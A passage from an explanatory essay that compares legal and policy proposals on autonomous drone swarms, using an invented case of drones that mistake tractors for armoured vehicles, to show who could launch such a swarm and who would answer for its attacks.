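### Speed, jamming and soldiers' lives

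Defenders of swarms usually add two reasons to Omand's. First, if every attack needs approval, an enemy can stop the whole swarm from attacking by jamming its radio links. Second, a swarm can spare soldiers. Swarmer's software reduced the crew for one type of mission from nine people to three, and a drone that finds its own targets needs fewer people close to the front.

These reasons don't all support the same arrangement. Speed is a good reason to have a human supervise attacks rather than approve each one, at least when missiles are coming in or a massed assault is crossing a field. It is a weaker reason for drones searching farmland, which can often circle while someone looks at the picture. Jamming is a reason not to depend on a link at all, so it counts against supervision as much as approval. An army that plans for jamming has to rely on the limits it set at launch. Protecting soldiers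 is a good reason to use drones, but whether it justifies letting drones choose targets depends on how much of the danger moves to farmers.

Critics answer that a person who remains on the loop under these conditions may have control in name only. At the March 2026 session, Stop Killer Robots argued that states should protect the "quality and substance" of human decisions as weapons become more autonomous, according to WILPF, an international women's peace organisation. Stop Killer Robots (2026) also told the session that responsibility is possible only where people have meaningful control. It wants to prohibit weapons that people can't meaningfully control and weapons that target people.

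People who consider the supervisor a real safeguard and people who say she is there for show could agree to look at how often supervisors stop a wrong attack in exercises. Defenders should be willing to provide these figures, and critics should accept them if they turn out well. None of the proposals includes a request that armies publish them.

### The 40 drones under each proposal

The proposals lead to different answers for the invented case, in which nobody has tested the swarm after heavy losses:

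| Proposal | Could the army launch this swarm? | Who would answer for the tractors? |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | No | Whoever approved the target, given time and a clear picture |
| Directive 3000.09 | Not if officials apply its testing rule strictly | The commander |
| ICRC | No, because nobody can anticipate its effects after losses | The state, and those who ordered a prohibited use |
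| Experts' text of September 2026 | Only if existing law allows it | States and individuals, under existing law |
| Omand | Yes, with suitable parameters and oversight | Whoever set the parameters |
| Russia | Yes, if the state considers its own form of control sufficient | States and individuals, under existing law |

An army could comply with a rule that someone must approve each attack by making the drones circle until a person had checked the target. If it then cut each check to two seconds to avoid long waits, it would still technically comply, but the farmer would be hardly any safer. The approver would be easy to blame, though the officer who set the time limit would deserve more of the blame.

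The missing test is the main problem under Directive 3000.09, which requires tests against an enemy who takes practicable countermeasures. Shooting down drones is the most obvious countermeasure to a swarm. Officials who applied the directive strictly would have sent the swarm back. If officials approved it anyway, the review would at least show which ones did. American doctrine would still make the commander responsible for the effects in his area, even if nobody had told him what the tests left out.

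The ICRC's conditions are stricter, but an army could meet them. Armoured vehicles are military by nature, so they are acceptable targets. The engineers would have to test how the swarm behaves after losing drones, and bar drones without neighbours from attacking. That would make the effects easier to anticipate but might not limit them enough. Even drones with neighbours can mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle, so the commander would still have to require more drones to agree, shrink the square or wait until the farmers had gone. The commander would also have to keep a supervisor who could intervene in time. Stop Killer Robots would probably still object if many attacks came at once, because the supervisor could check only a few of them.

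The experts' text would cover the swarm without clearly forbidding it. A government could argue that the limits on area, time and target amounted to human control, and that the effect of losses "can be understood" because a competent engineer could have calculated it. Its opponents could argue that the commander couldn't limit effects he didn't know about. Because the text is not binding, a court would have to decide between them using the older treaties.

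Omand's proposal would give investigators useful evidence by recording the commander's estimate. If the commander had entered 5 per cent civilians for a square where half the vehicles were tractors, they could ask where he got the figure. If he had entered an honest estimate and the swarm failed because of its composition rule, responsibility would move back to the engineers and whoever accepted their tests.

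The supervisor is mainly responsible only if a rule gives her the decision on each target, or if she had the time and the communications link to stop an attack and chose not to. Under a binding ban on weapons with unpredictable effects, the launch itself would be the violation, so the army could not defend itself by saying that a human was supervising. A victim's family would still have to prove that nobody could have predicted the effects, which would require the army's test reports.
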